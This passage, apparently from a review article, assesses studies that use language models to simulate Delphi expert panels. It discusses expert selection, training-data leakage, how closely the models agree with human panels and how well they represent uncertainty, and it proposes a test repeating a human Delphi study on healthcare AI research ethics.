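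The benchmark also depends on who counts as an expert. In *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, eight less experienced practitioners, who would have qualified for many Delphi studies, also answered the strength-training questionnaire. Their ratings pointed in the same direction as the senior panel's only 65 percent of the time. The paper treats this as evidence that including them would have lowered the quality of the results. That may be true, but quality was judged against the senior panel's answers, so anyone who disagreed with them was bound to look worse.

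A better approach is to recruit two human panels and check whether the simulated panel differs more from either of them than they differ from each other. Of the comparisons described here, only the malware study had the two human panels this requires.

### When the model may have seen the answers

A model can match a human panel because the panel's report was in its training data. The pathology study has been freely available since 2023, and Pantanowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been trained on it. They also did not prevent the models from using information about later developments in AI, which the original experts had to predict.

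*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* tried to prevent this by telling Gemini to use only evidence from before each expert group met. But Gemini 2.5 Pro came out after all six reports, and the instruction couldn't remove anything it had learned about them in training. The prospective test with sleep specialists has a similar weakness, because its questions came from one of the published reports.

*Scalable Delphi* best handles the problem of models remembering published results. Early results from one of its three benchmarks were old enough that they may have been in the training data, so Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall each agent's score without any other information. The errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, about three to four times as large as in the main test. When they limited the main test to agents whose results appeared after the models' training ended,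 the errors rose only slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points, so memory evidently does not explain most of the accuracy. Both cybersecurity studies with human experts were also published after the models' training data ended.

Leaked data can inflate agreement with human panels, but a poor match is not evidence that nothing leaked, because a model can have access to the answer and still give a different one. The 2019 ice-sheet study could have been in the training data of both models, yet their estimates for 2050 were half the human ones. In the Korean reactor simulations, every simulated panel reached the opposite decision from the real citizens, even though all the models had access to the citizens' decision.

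### Why agreement is not enough

How well a model agrees with experts depends heavily on the questions. Gemini agreed with almost all the conclusions in *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, many of which were well established in the medical literature. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (2026) compared several models with an international panel on harder cases, in early breast cancer. The models' first choice of treatment matched the panel's on 54 to 64 percent of questions. When the panel's choice only had to be among a model's top two, the rate was 77 to 89 percent, but on a question with three options, two options picked at random would include the panel's choice two-thirds of the time.

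Asking models to approve existing conclusions is easier still. *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications* (2025) asked 11 models, once each, whether they agreed or disagreed with 31 statements published by an international group of obesity specialists. A model that tends to accept whatever it reads could score well without knowing much about obesity. Mixing in false or reversed statements would have made the test more demanding. The researchers did not count the 11 models as independent samples, because several share training data or a common design.

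A simulated panel can also match the experts' average while misrepresenting how uncertain they are. In the ransomware study, one measure of the spread within each panel fell by about a quarter for the human experts after feedback, from 0.73 to 0.55. It fell from 0.49 to 0.19 for Opus 4.1 and from 0.10 to 0.08 for GPT-5.1, whose panelists disagreed little from the start. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and from differences between base models. The plausible ranges that panelists gave with their estimates are less useful, because they contained the true value only 39 to 80 percent of the time in the benchmark tests.

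Even if a simulated panel matched the experts perfectly, both could be wrong. The pathology panel's forecasts are for 2030, so nobody can yet tell whether the experts or the models did better. Models also learn from the articles, guidelines and textbooks that experts write, so if a whole field has underestimated a risk, a model trained on its publications will probably underestimate it too. Pantanowitz and colleagues themselves warn against treating the models' higher consensus as a sign of validity. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* found systematic differences between models and human security experts, and so advises researchers not to substitute models for those experts.

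### The missing test on ethical guidelines

No published study seems to have repeated a human Delphi on ethical guidelines with language models. This gap is important because the studies closest to a real Delphi procedure were about risks, and agreement on the likely number of ransomware attacks is weak evidence of agreement on who should be held responsible for them.

*Development of research ethics guidelines for healthcare generative artificial intelligence* (2026) now provides a suitable human study for comparison. It used three rounds to draw up rules for medical researchers who work with generative AI, and its appendices include the whole questionnaire. In the second round, 32 specialists rated or ranked 56 items, including who should bear legal responsibility when an AI error harms a research participant. The options included the lead researcher, the developer, the institution and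 shared responsibility. Twenty-seven people answered the third round, which returned to the unresolved items and added more detailed questions.

Anyone repeating the human study would have to copy the panel's make-up as well as the questions. Participants could name more than one field, and 10 of the 32 described themselves as data scientists, 9 as AI researchers and 7 as bioethicists. A simulated panel made up entirely of bioethicists might give different answers simply because of its make-up. The human panel's own make-up is hard to establish. The number who said they were experts on, or members of, an ethics review board rose from one to three between the second and third rounds, although the panel had shrunk.

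The appendices also include the finished guidelines, so the test would need models whose training data ended before the study appeared. Most of the questions are about how important a safeguard is. Models that lean toward positive ratings, as GPT-4 did on the office scenarios, could match the experts on these questions by rating every safeguard as important.

The ranking questions would be more revealing because a panelist has to put something last. The specialists' final guidelines rank medical standards and evidence first among the values that healthcare AI should follow, ahead of patients' safety, welfare and autonomy, and rank the efficient use of medical resources last. If a simulated panel produced this order without having seen the study, that would be much better evidence that models can predict an ethics panel's judgments than if it only agreed that data security matters.
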